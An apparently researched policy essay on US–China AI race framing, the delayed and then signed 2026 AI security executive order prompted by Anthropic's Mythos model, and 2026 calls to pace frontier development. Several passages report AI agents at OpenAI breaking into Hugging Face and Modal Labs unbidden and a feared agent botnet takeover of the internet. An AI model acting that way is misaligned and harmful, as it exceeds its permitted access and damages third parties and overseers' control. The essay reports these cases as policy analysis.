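Wang also bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". R1 had been released the day before, and few Americans had heard of it. Another of Liu's examples is the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing. Soon afterwards he started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

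The last two rows of the table show that Anthropic and Nvidia both accepted that there was a race with China but drew opposite conclusions about chip sales, the policy that mattered most to their businesses. At an Axios event in September 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under control but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. If the same premise can justify both selling chips and refusing to sell them, people are probably choosing the policy for other reasons, such as their revenue or their beliefs about AGI.

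Evidence of this kind shows who used the story and who stood to gain, but not that the story changed a decision. Liu notes, for example, that Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, but Wang warned the congressional subcommittee in 2023, so that testimony did not win the deal. The argument clearly failed in the Senate, which voted 99–1 against the ban on state laws after the ban's supporters had run advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

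Liu and her co-authors concentrate on technology companies, but other people spread the story too. In their review of writing about an "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that state officials and policy commentators largely shaped that version of the story by treating AI as a matter of national security. They also report the criticism that this version exaggerates the threat from China and serves technology and defence companies. Military leaders with no commercial interest may believe in the race because their job is to prepare for one.

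The critics have funders as well. Transformer, which Hashim edits, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. It has close links with Anthropic, and it funded CSET and RAND, which Liu names among the influences on Biden's China policy. Liu is criticising organisations that share her funder, which counts in her favour. But the foundation has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and people who share that worry have a reason to distrust any argument for haste. Governments pay for some of the analysis too. Späth (2026) wrote *The Great AI Game* for the institute oiip as part of its cooperation with Austria's Ministry of Defence.

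### What China's leaders appear to want

The best evidence comes from plans that Chinese officials wrote for other Chinese officials, because these plans are instructions to ministries and provinces. The AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government wrote that it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious phrase in a document that sets firm goals for other technologies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, told Liu that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

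Language causes some of the confusion. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It can describe a system that is useful in many industries, without implying a machine that matches people at everything. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, the internet and electricity, which countries competed over without any of them winning.

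Some heads of Chinese companies want AGI in the American sense. DeepSeek's founder has made it his company's goal, the head of Zhipu has said the same, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's primary objective in 2025. But these companies have much less money for it than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time Liu wrote, including from selling shares to the public, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, cited reports that Alibaba would exceed a $50 billion plan for AI and that large American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's plan covers three years, so the yearly difference is greater than these figures suggest, though the American total covers several companies.

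Chan wrote that if everything depended on computing power and a race to AGI, the United States would have "the decisive advantage". He told Liu that Chinese developers were instead competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads an AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, think that a truly general AI would need a body so that it could act in the world.

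A government that wanted to build AGI quickly would have to gather its scarce advanced chips into a few large projects. Liu reports no concerted attempt to do this in China, which is the most important evidence that China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States shows the level of secrecy and technology controls that the nuclear arms race involved. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that no race to AGI was yet under way in 2025, but it adds little independent support because two of Rendall's co-authors wrote it.

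Another possible explanation for China's emphasis on applications is that it can't get enough chips to do anything else. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. If scarcity explains the policy, we can infer less from it about what China's leaders want, and the policy could change once Chinese factories can make better chips.

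### What public sources cannot settle

Public documents show what a government is willing to tell its own officials, but not what Xi hears in private, what the military's laboratories are doing, or how many smuggled chips are in Chinese data centres. A secret AGI programme would not appear in a five-year plan. Outsiders also can't tell whether Chinese leaders doubt that AGI is near or just prefer not to alarm Washington.

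Beijing can evidently keep a large technical programme quiet, which is a reason to be careful when judging whether China is racing. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret, state-coordinated project in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips, and that people involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, but the project had run for years while outside experts thought China was much further from such a machine.

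Secrecy about AGI would be harder in one respect, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. American intelligence agencies can watch for new power lines and large data centres, and trade data give some idea of imports. The agencies could tell from these signs that China was building much more computing capacity, but not whether engineers were using it to run shopping assistants or to train an AGI, since the same data centres can do both.

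Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that China was "not presently racing towards AGI". The word "presently" is important because their evidence covers the government's priorities in only one year. That is enough to reject a confident claim that China is racing, but not to rule out that it will race later.

### The case that the race is real

People who believe there is an AI race have good arguments that don't depend on anyone's speeches. AI already has military uses. An expert named Mahmood told Congress that Iran had recently used weapons systems powered by Chinese AI technology to attack American troops, according to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. American and Chinese forces both buy AI for intelligence, planning and drones. If AI affects the outcome of a war over Taiwan even slightly, a defence minister can't treat a Chinese lead as only a commercial matter.

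The gap is also short. Four months separated o1 from R1, and the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that a 2026 Stanford study found China catching up rapidly. Chinese companies can close part of the gap through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the American government waited for proof of Chinese intentions, it might lose a lead of a few months before the proof came.

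The Washington Examiner goes further and claims that Chinese companies closed the gap at the Communist Party's behest. Catching up does not prove that anyone ordered it, and DeepSeek was privately funded, which counts against the claim in its case. A weaker version is easier to defend. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing uses every tool of state power to favour its own companies, and that it accepts the benefits of trade agreements while preventing other countries from enforcing them. If that is right, Chinese companies can be a strategic problem without being ordered to race. That would also be a reason to doubt any promise to slow down that nobody can check.

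A country can change its intentions faster than it can build industrial capacity. One that spends ten years putting AI into its hospitals, cars and power stations will have trained engineers, data centres and a chip industry, and it could turn all of them towards AGI if its leaders became convinced that AGI was close. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument in 2024. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI and then become a formidable competitor, so evidence of its indifference today would be little comfort. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that the ability to use AI on a large scale matters far more than having the best model. If they are right, China's emphasis on applications doesn't show that it has opted out of the competition, since it may be ahead in the ability that matters more.

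Finally, someone with a financial interest in a claim may still be right. Convair's executive was wrong about Soviet missiles, but not because he had an interest in selling missiles. A company that builds frontier models may exaggerate, but it also knows better than most outsiders how close its rivals are.

This case is strong enough to justify spending on defence research, protecting model weights from theft and watching Chinese computing capacity closely. To justify weaker safety rules, someone would also have to show that a particular rule would delay American developers enough to lose the lead, and that losing the lead would be worse than the accident the rule might prevent. Senator Ted Cruz assumed both when he told Americans in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to outrace it and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". The copying also weakens the argument for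 looser rules, because better security at American laboratories might protect more of the lead than faster development would.

### Four contests under one name

Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask what each side is supposed to be racing for, because the evidence is very different for AGI, markets, chips and weapons. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that competition with China and the risks are real, but thinks the account of a decisive race to AGI is incomplete.

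The contest to build AGI is mainly between American companies. Several Chinese laboratories have joined it with far less money, and no public evidence shows that the Chinese state has. A finish line is most plausible in this contest, but Arbel and Tokson doubt that even this one has one. They expect diminishing returns from AI that improves itself, and think progress would soon depend on electricity and industrial capacity, where China is strong.

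The two governments openly compete for customers. American officials want other countries to buy American chips and software, and *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) proposes a strategy for exporting to poorer countries. Chinese companies offer models that anyone can download for free. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the success of those models pushed American companies, including OpenAI, to release some of their own in the same way. This contest has no end, and buyers want reliable products, so companies have some reason to test them properly. But once a company has released a model for download, it can't withdraw it if somebody discovers a dangerous use.

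The struggle over chips comes closest to a security dilemma. The United States restricts sales because it fears what China would do with the chips, and China tries to make its own because it fears being cut off. Each step gives the other side more reason to take the next. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China would look for leverage elsewhere, including around Taiwan. Both governments are clearly trying to win, and they would probably keep trying even if everyone stopped using the word "race". But besides the H20, the United States has agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing either.

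Military use is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, and it is where talk of a race has most directly affected a decision about safety. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems, arguing that military AI would be a race and that "speed wins". According to Arbel and Tokson, he added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". China may well be competing hard in this field, and Hegseth may have seen secret evidence that it is. But he made this judgment for every system at once, before anyone had measured how long a particular test would take or how badly a particular system might fail.

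## The AI executive order postponed in May 2026

On 21 May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity a few hours before the ceremony, saying that he did not want to risk America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed almost the same text. Officials had drafted the order in response to a milestone demonstration, this time by an American company, Anthropic, which made them want to test new models before release.

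### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extremely good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). Earlier models could find flaws, but they struggled to work out whether an attacker could use them. Mythos could do this, and it could also combine several unrepaired flaws into a single attack.

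Defenders can use the same ability to repair software if they get the model before attackers do. Anthropic therefore kept Mythos from the public and gave it to a small group of technology and financial companies. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, was already using Mythos. White House officials had stopped Anthropic from giving the model to several dozen more organisations.

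They had no written procedure for such decisions. Kahn (2026) points out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that they did not watch OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely, although tests by OpenAI and a British government institute found it almost as capable.

### The draft order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already ran a voluntary testing programme. OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to it, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had recently agreed to join. But Kahn notes that the centre's experts did not necessarily have access to secret information or the hacking expertise of the intelligence agencies. The new order would give those agencies a larger role.

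The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, dealt mostly with the government's own defences. The disputed part would have let a developer ask whether a model it was working on counted as a "covered frontier model", a label that the NSA's director would give to models with advanced hacking ability. If it did, the developer could let the government examine it for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Under another clause, nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing.

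The 90 days in the draft came before the release to trusted partners, not before public release as many news reports said, so the public might have waited longer. But 90 days was a maximum, and a company could offer less time or none. The draft also set the threshold by hacking ability alone, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not have qualified.

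### The events of 21 May

The White House described the order to companies on Tuesday 19 May. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, also received a briefing that week. He told officials he could accept the order but wanted a shorter review, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of The Washington Post's account. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon.

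Sacks began raising objections that night and called Trump on Thursday morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington.

Trump explained the postponement at an event about refrigerants. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Even in public, he gave an economic reason as well. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him praising AI for creating jobs and saying the order "could have been a blocker".

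### Who pressed for the delay

The detailed accounts agree about Sacks's role. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, base their account of it on a senior White House official and two other people, all unnamed. Sacks reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow innovation and harm America in its race with China, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory. The Post adds that he feared delays to minor updates and abuse by a future president. Officials answered that minor updates were exempt and that a future president could ignore the order anyway.

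Sacks did not comment to Politico, which published the report by Cai and colleagues. The official who said that Sacks had "derailed" the order seems to have been on the losing side and so had a reason to blame an outsider.

The accounts conflict over whether Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke to Trump before he decided to postpone the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Post, citing three people, reported that calls with the two men helped persuade him to postpone it. But one person familiar with the events told the Post that they spoke to Trump on Thursday afternoon, after he had decided. Musk wrote that he, too, spoke to Trump after the decision and that he still didn't know what was in the order. Meta also said Zuckerberg's call came after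 the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*.

Both men had an interest in denying the story, but their denials fit that person's timeline. If the timeline is right, the two men cannot have caused the postponement, though they may have made Trump less willing to reconsider. But the story became simpler as other outlets repeated it. The headline of Mint's summary of the Post's report, *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, has Trump walking away "minutes later".

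Semafor describes a less direct route, citing an unstated number of unnamed sources. They said that Musk and others succeeded by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and to the vice president's staff. The council's role is slightly surprising because its director, Kevin Hassett, had suggested a week earlier that the government might approve AI models as it approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had publicly rebuked him for it.

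The companies were divided too. OpenAI and Anthropic supported voluntary reviews, although they made the two models that most worried officials. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had told reporters that the company wanted some version of government testing to become compulsory. Both companies may have preferred a written procedure to the improvised control of Mythos. Three people told Politico that industry officials had asked for a 14-day review instead of a 90-day one, but Politico did not name the companies. Some of those companies may have wanted both the order and a shorter review.

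Vanity may also have contributed to the delay. Four people told Politico that the order was postponed partly because chief executives could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send less senior people. Some of Nextgov's four sources also mentioned absent executives.

### What changed by 2 June

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that they could not delay it forever while models grew more powerful. Sacks joined a meeting by phone on Monday 1 June. Trump approved a new version that night, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day review, and signed it in private the next day.

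The table compares Gizmodo's draft with the signed text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Innovation, security and "global AI dominance" | Same |
| Government networks | Agencies begin strengthening defences within 30 days | Same |
| Software flaws | Treasury forms a voluntary clearinghouse with industry within 30 days to find and repair them | Same |
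| Money and staff | Officials look for grant money within 30 days and expand hiring within 60 | Same |
| Which models count | NSA's director decides, using secret tests of hacking ability | Same |
| Government access before other partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Officials consulted on the tests and reviews | Include the head of the government's standards institute | Add the commerce secretary, who oversees the institute |
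| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Same |
| Crime | Attorney General gives priority to prosecuting hacking with AI | Same |

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies the same two differences. BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly the vice president's lawyer, thought Sacks had perhaps won the dispute over the delay but lost the larger one.

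The shorter review period could still matter for safety. One tester reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities took two months to find, so a government team with 30 days would have to work faster or rely on the company's own tests.

Opinions on the signed order were as divided as before. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that officials would use such open-ended orders to gain control over many other parts of AI development.

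The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July as the deadline for the clearinghouse and 1 August for the secret tests and the review framework. A limited search found no public confirmation that agencies met these deadlines or that any developer has submitted a model under the order. Agencies and developers may still have acted, since the tests are classified and companies may want to keep their part in the reviews confidential.

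### How much the race argument did

Belief in a race with China could lead an official to support the order or to oppose it. Some officials who supported the order said that without reviews China could exploit new models to attack the United States. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Hegseth was among the officials who feared that too little regulation would help America's rivals. He reportedly thought the order did not go far enough, although he had told the armed forces that "speed wins". When Trump signed the order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) listed keeping America the global leader in AI among its aims.

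The June text suggests that the length of the review mattered more to the outcome than the race did. Nothing in the accounts suggests that America's lead had changed in twelve days, yet Trump signed once officials had shortened the review. A shorter review would also reduce the lead less, so the change fits both explanations. But WIRED's sources say that the industry's acceptance of 30 days satisfied him, and none of the accounts mentions an estimate of how much either review period would reduce the lead.

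A government review would probably have done little to reduce the lead if the lead means having the most capable model. A developer can train its next model while the government tests the last one, so a review delays sales more than research. Sacks had said on his podcast that month that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. If so, the government could have done its review during that wait. His warning makes more sense if winning means getting the world to use American technology, as he had said in 2025, because delaying a model's release also delays its adoption by customers.

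A review could also have taken longer than planned. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order, but they accepted that a company taking part would release its models later than one that did not. They also doubted that the Commerce Department's centre could test every model in time, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months.

The other explanations also have weaknesses. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", but he signed a voluntary scheme less than two weeks later. The executives' absence may have annoyed him, but he did not need them there to sign the order in June. Agencies had also argued over who should run the tests, and some in the industry could not see why the Treasury had such a large role. Yet the Treasury kept that role in the signed order, and the only visible concession was the mention of the commerce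 secretary.

Sacks probably persuaded Trump with several arguments, and the one about China was the easiest to repeat in public. The need to avoid losing to China is a more attractive reason for stopping a safety measure than some companies' objection that 90 days is too long. If so, the race argument made the delay easier to defend and perhaps helped to shorten the review, but was not the main source of the opposition.

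Several kinds of evidence could test this. White House phone logs would show whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before or after his decision. The companies' written comments on the draft would be more useful. If the companies complained about lost sales in private and mentioned China only in public, the race argument was largely a pretext. It would also help to know whether anyone offered Trump a 30-day review on the morning of 21 May. If he would have signed that version, the length of the review was the obstacle, but if he refused it, Sacks must have persuaded him of a broader objection. Most presidential records stay closed for at least five years after a president leaves office, so the answer may depend on whether the participants talk.

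According to WIRED, Bessent wanted to explore a similar arrangement for advanced AI with Beijing, but the delay put off those talks until the administration had settled its own policy.

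## Calls to slow down and the US–China talks of 2026

When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, similar to the talks Bessent had wanted in the spring. In the two months before the visit, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, and then the heads of several of the largest ones, had asked for a way to slow AI development, a harder goal than dialogue. Politicians in Washington responded by pointing to China, so if race framing prevents cooperation, it could easily have done so here.

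### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor.

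The letter's signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if this became necessary. They had not yet asked for a slowdown, although CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a demand for one.

The signatories' reason, according to the text reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. Nobody could predict how much faster AI would then improve. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI expected the need to slow down to arise "at some point in the future". Signing did not require anyone to delay a product, so the signatures are better evidence that people were worried than that they would give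 anything up.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs. Sam Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. The break-in was also a milestone demonstration, but it showed rivals a danger they shared and made them more willing to cooperate.

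### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in a January essay (summarised in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks*, 2026) that keeping chips from China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully. He also doubted that people could restrain themselves when the prize was so large. He went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

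Two developments had persuaded Amodei. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on a crime nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

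Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models then were too weak to deceive or attack anyone coherently, and he compared studying them for such dangers to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

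He did not want companies to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether it kept its safety promises, and they would report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, since competitors who jointly hold back their products may break the laws against cartels.
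3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they could verify them.

Amodei proposed both putting pressure on China and negotiating with it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the forms of pressure: limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, describes four levels of negotiation. The lowest is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement falls between them. Amodei compared this limit with SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles.

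Amodei argues that the United States can both slow down and stay ahead because its lead gives it time to slow down. If American companies slow down together, none of them loses customers to another. If Chinese companies can't buy the best chips or copy the best models, they can't use the time to overtake them. The plan therefore depends on how long the lead is and how quickly a slowdown would use it up.

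### How much time a lead can buy

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about six or seven months behind American ones. The table assumes a lead of 6.5 months, with both countries advancing at the same speed until American companies drop to half speed. It shows how long those companies could continue at half speed before China caught up, and how much the slowdown would delay them in reaching any given level of capability.

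| Chinese speed | Months until the lead is gone | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 13 | 6.5 months |
| Three quarters | 26 | 13 months |
| Three fifths | 65 | 32.5 months |
| Half | Never | No limit |

In the first row, the extra time equals the lead, however much American companies slow down. If they stopped completely, the lead would be gone in 6.5 months. If they slowed by a tenth, it would last 65 months, but the extra time would still be only 6.5 months. So while China continues at full speed, American companies can't gain Amodei's extra year or two without falling behind. China would also have to slow down, either by agreement or because it can't keep up.

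ChinaTalk thinks China couldn't keep up. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream. The laboratories train on the answers of American models, use methods that American companies have shown to work, and hire the same suppliers of training data. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies limited their computing power or their use of AI in research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If they kept developing at full speed but held back finished models for testing, they might lose nothing, because Chinese companies would have to wait for the models too.

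These estimates are encouraging but uncertain. No outsider can measure how much Chinese laboratories gain by following, and ideas also spread through published papers, departing employees and spies, even when a company delays a product.

A year or two may also be too little. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, and Amodei's plan depends on it being quick. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. No American lead is that long, so Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in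 *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism about the outcome without arguing for it.

### Five premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner used the idea that a lead buys safety in 2024 as a reason to go faster, and Amodei used it in 2026 as a reason why America could afford to go slower. Their arguments share most of their premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, and if the United States stops, China may be first.
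2. A Chinese lead would be a grave danger.
3. A developer that is well ahead can afford precautions that one in a close race can't.
4. The United States can keep its lead without provoking China into an attack or a faster race.
5. When the dangerous moment comes, Americans will spend their lead on safety.

Public evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence is weak, as the debate after DeepSeek R1 showed. Defenders of talk of an AI race can reply that China's leaders may change their minds.

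The danger of a Chinese lead depends on which capabilities it is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. Bauschard (2026) raises these questions in *The Race to What?*, though he agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. A country with a slightly better model still needs factories, electricity, engineers and allies to win a war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that spies could make any advantage short-lived. The natural reply is that a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI improves itself, because the country ahead might make years of progress in that time.

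*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes a problem with that reply. The case for racing depends largely on the assumption that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. But if that is true, every rival has a strong reason to stop the United States from getting it, by sabotage or even by war, which makes the race very dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would start a war lightly. They say leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop work that looks harmless. They think the risk would be greater if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, would also become more dangerous.

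Amodei's defenders can answer that export controls lengthen a lead by slowing the rival, so American companies can stay ahead without rushing or skipping tests. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a longer lead allows more safety, but controls may also raise the runner-up's enmity, which reduces safety. If controls lengthened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the front runner's best level of safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38.

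The last premise, that Americans would use their lead to work on safety, is the easiest to doubt. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned, and that an American monopoly on it could help a dictator in the United States. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this danger.

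A defender could say that companies would do the spending whatever the White House thought, and that embedded evaluators would let outsiders check on them. This is a fair answer as long as the companies remain free to choose. But the evaluators in Amodei's plan could only observe, assess and report, so they could not stop a company that had decided to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement. They consider the contest a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it knew that the other would too. A column in The New Indian Express describes a similar model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's cases, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it, which is what Amodei fears. According to the column, this case ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it runs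 short of chips. The columnist counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing information about accidents with Beijing. Still, a shortage of chips could delay the laggard while its leaders became more afraid of a catastrophe.

### Support from companies, refusal from Washington

Altman agreed publicly that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei too. Companies that would have to slow down together had endorsed the principle within days, but Altman's promise about evaluators was the only specific commitment among these replies.

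In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of AI development could protect whichever company was leading when it took effect. This doesn't explain OpenAI's support for a limit, unless both companies expected it to hurt smaller competitors more.

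Most politicians responded by citing the AI race. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said on 15 September that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they built, but thought it important to stay ahead of China. The New Indian Express quoted him as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. President Trump declared that "whoever wins AI, wins" and called fear of AI a "hoax".

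These remarks are a pure example of race framing. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* had already described the same belief as common among American policymakers and think tanks. Journalists also used it against Amodei, as Leavy (2026) did in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Anthropic had made a version of the argument itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) reports that the company published a paper on 14 May, during an earlier visit by Trump to China, urging Washington to close the gaps in its chip controls and secure a lasting lead. Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead" in AI and warned against squandering America's advantage. Four months later, its chief executive asked politicians to slow down somewhat, and they replied that the advantage was too important to risk.

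This came close to testing Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety. The head of a leading American company said the time had come to do this, and the president refused. Perhaps Trump would agree if a worse accident happened, or if the lead were longer. But his refusal supports the critics' doubt that a government that values a lead so highly will choose to use it this way.

### How Beijing heard it

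China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper good global governance of AI. He called for open development that benefits everyone and did not reject talks.

Two days later the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a blunter article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). It quoted three Chinese commentators who thought that Amodei and the politicians opposing him both wanted to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, said that when it becomes harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no company would actually slow down. Li Yong, of a trade association, thought talk of runaway AI gave companies an excuse for huge investments that had not yet produced an overwhelming lead.

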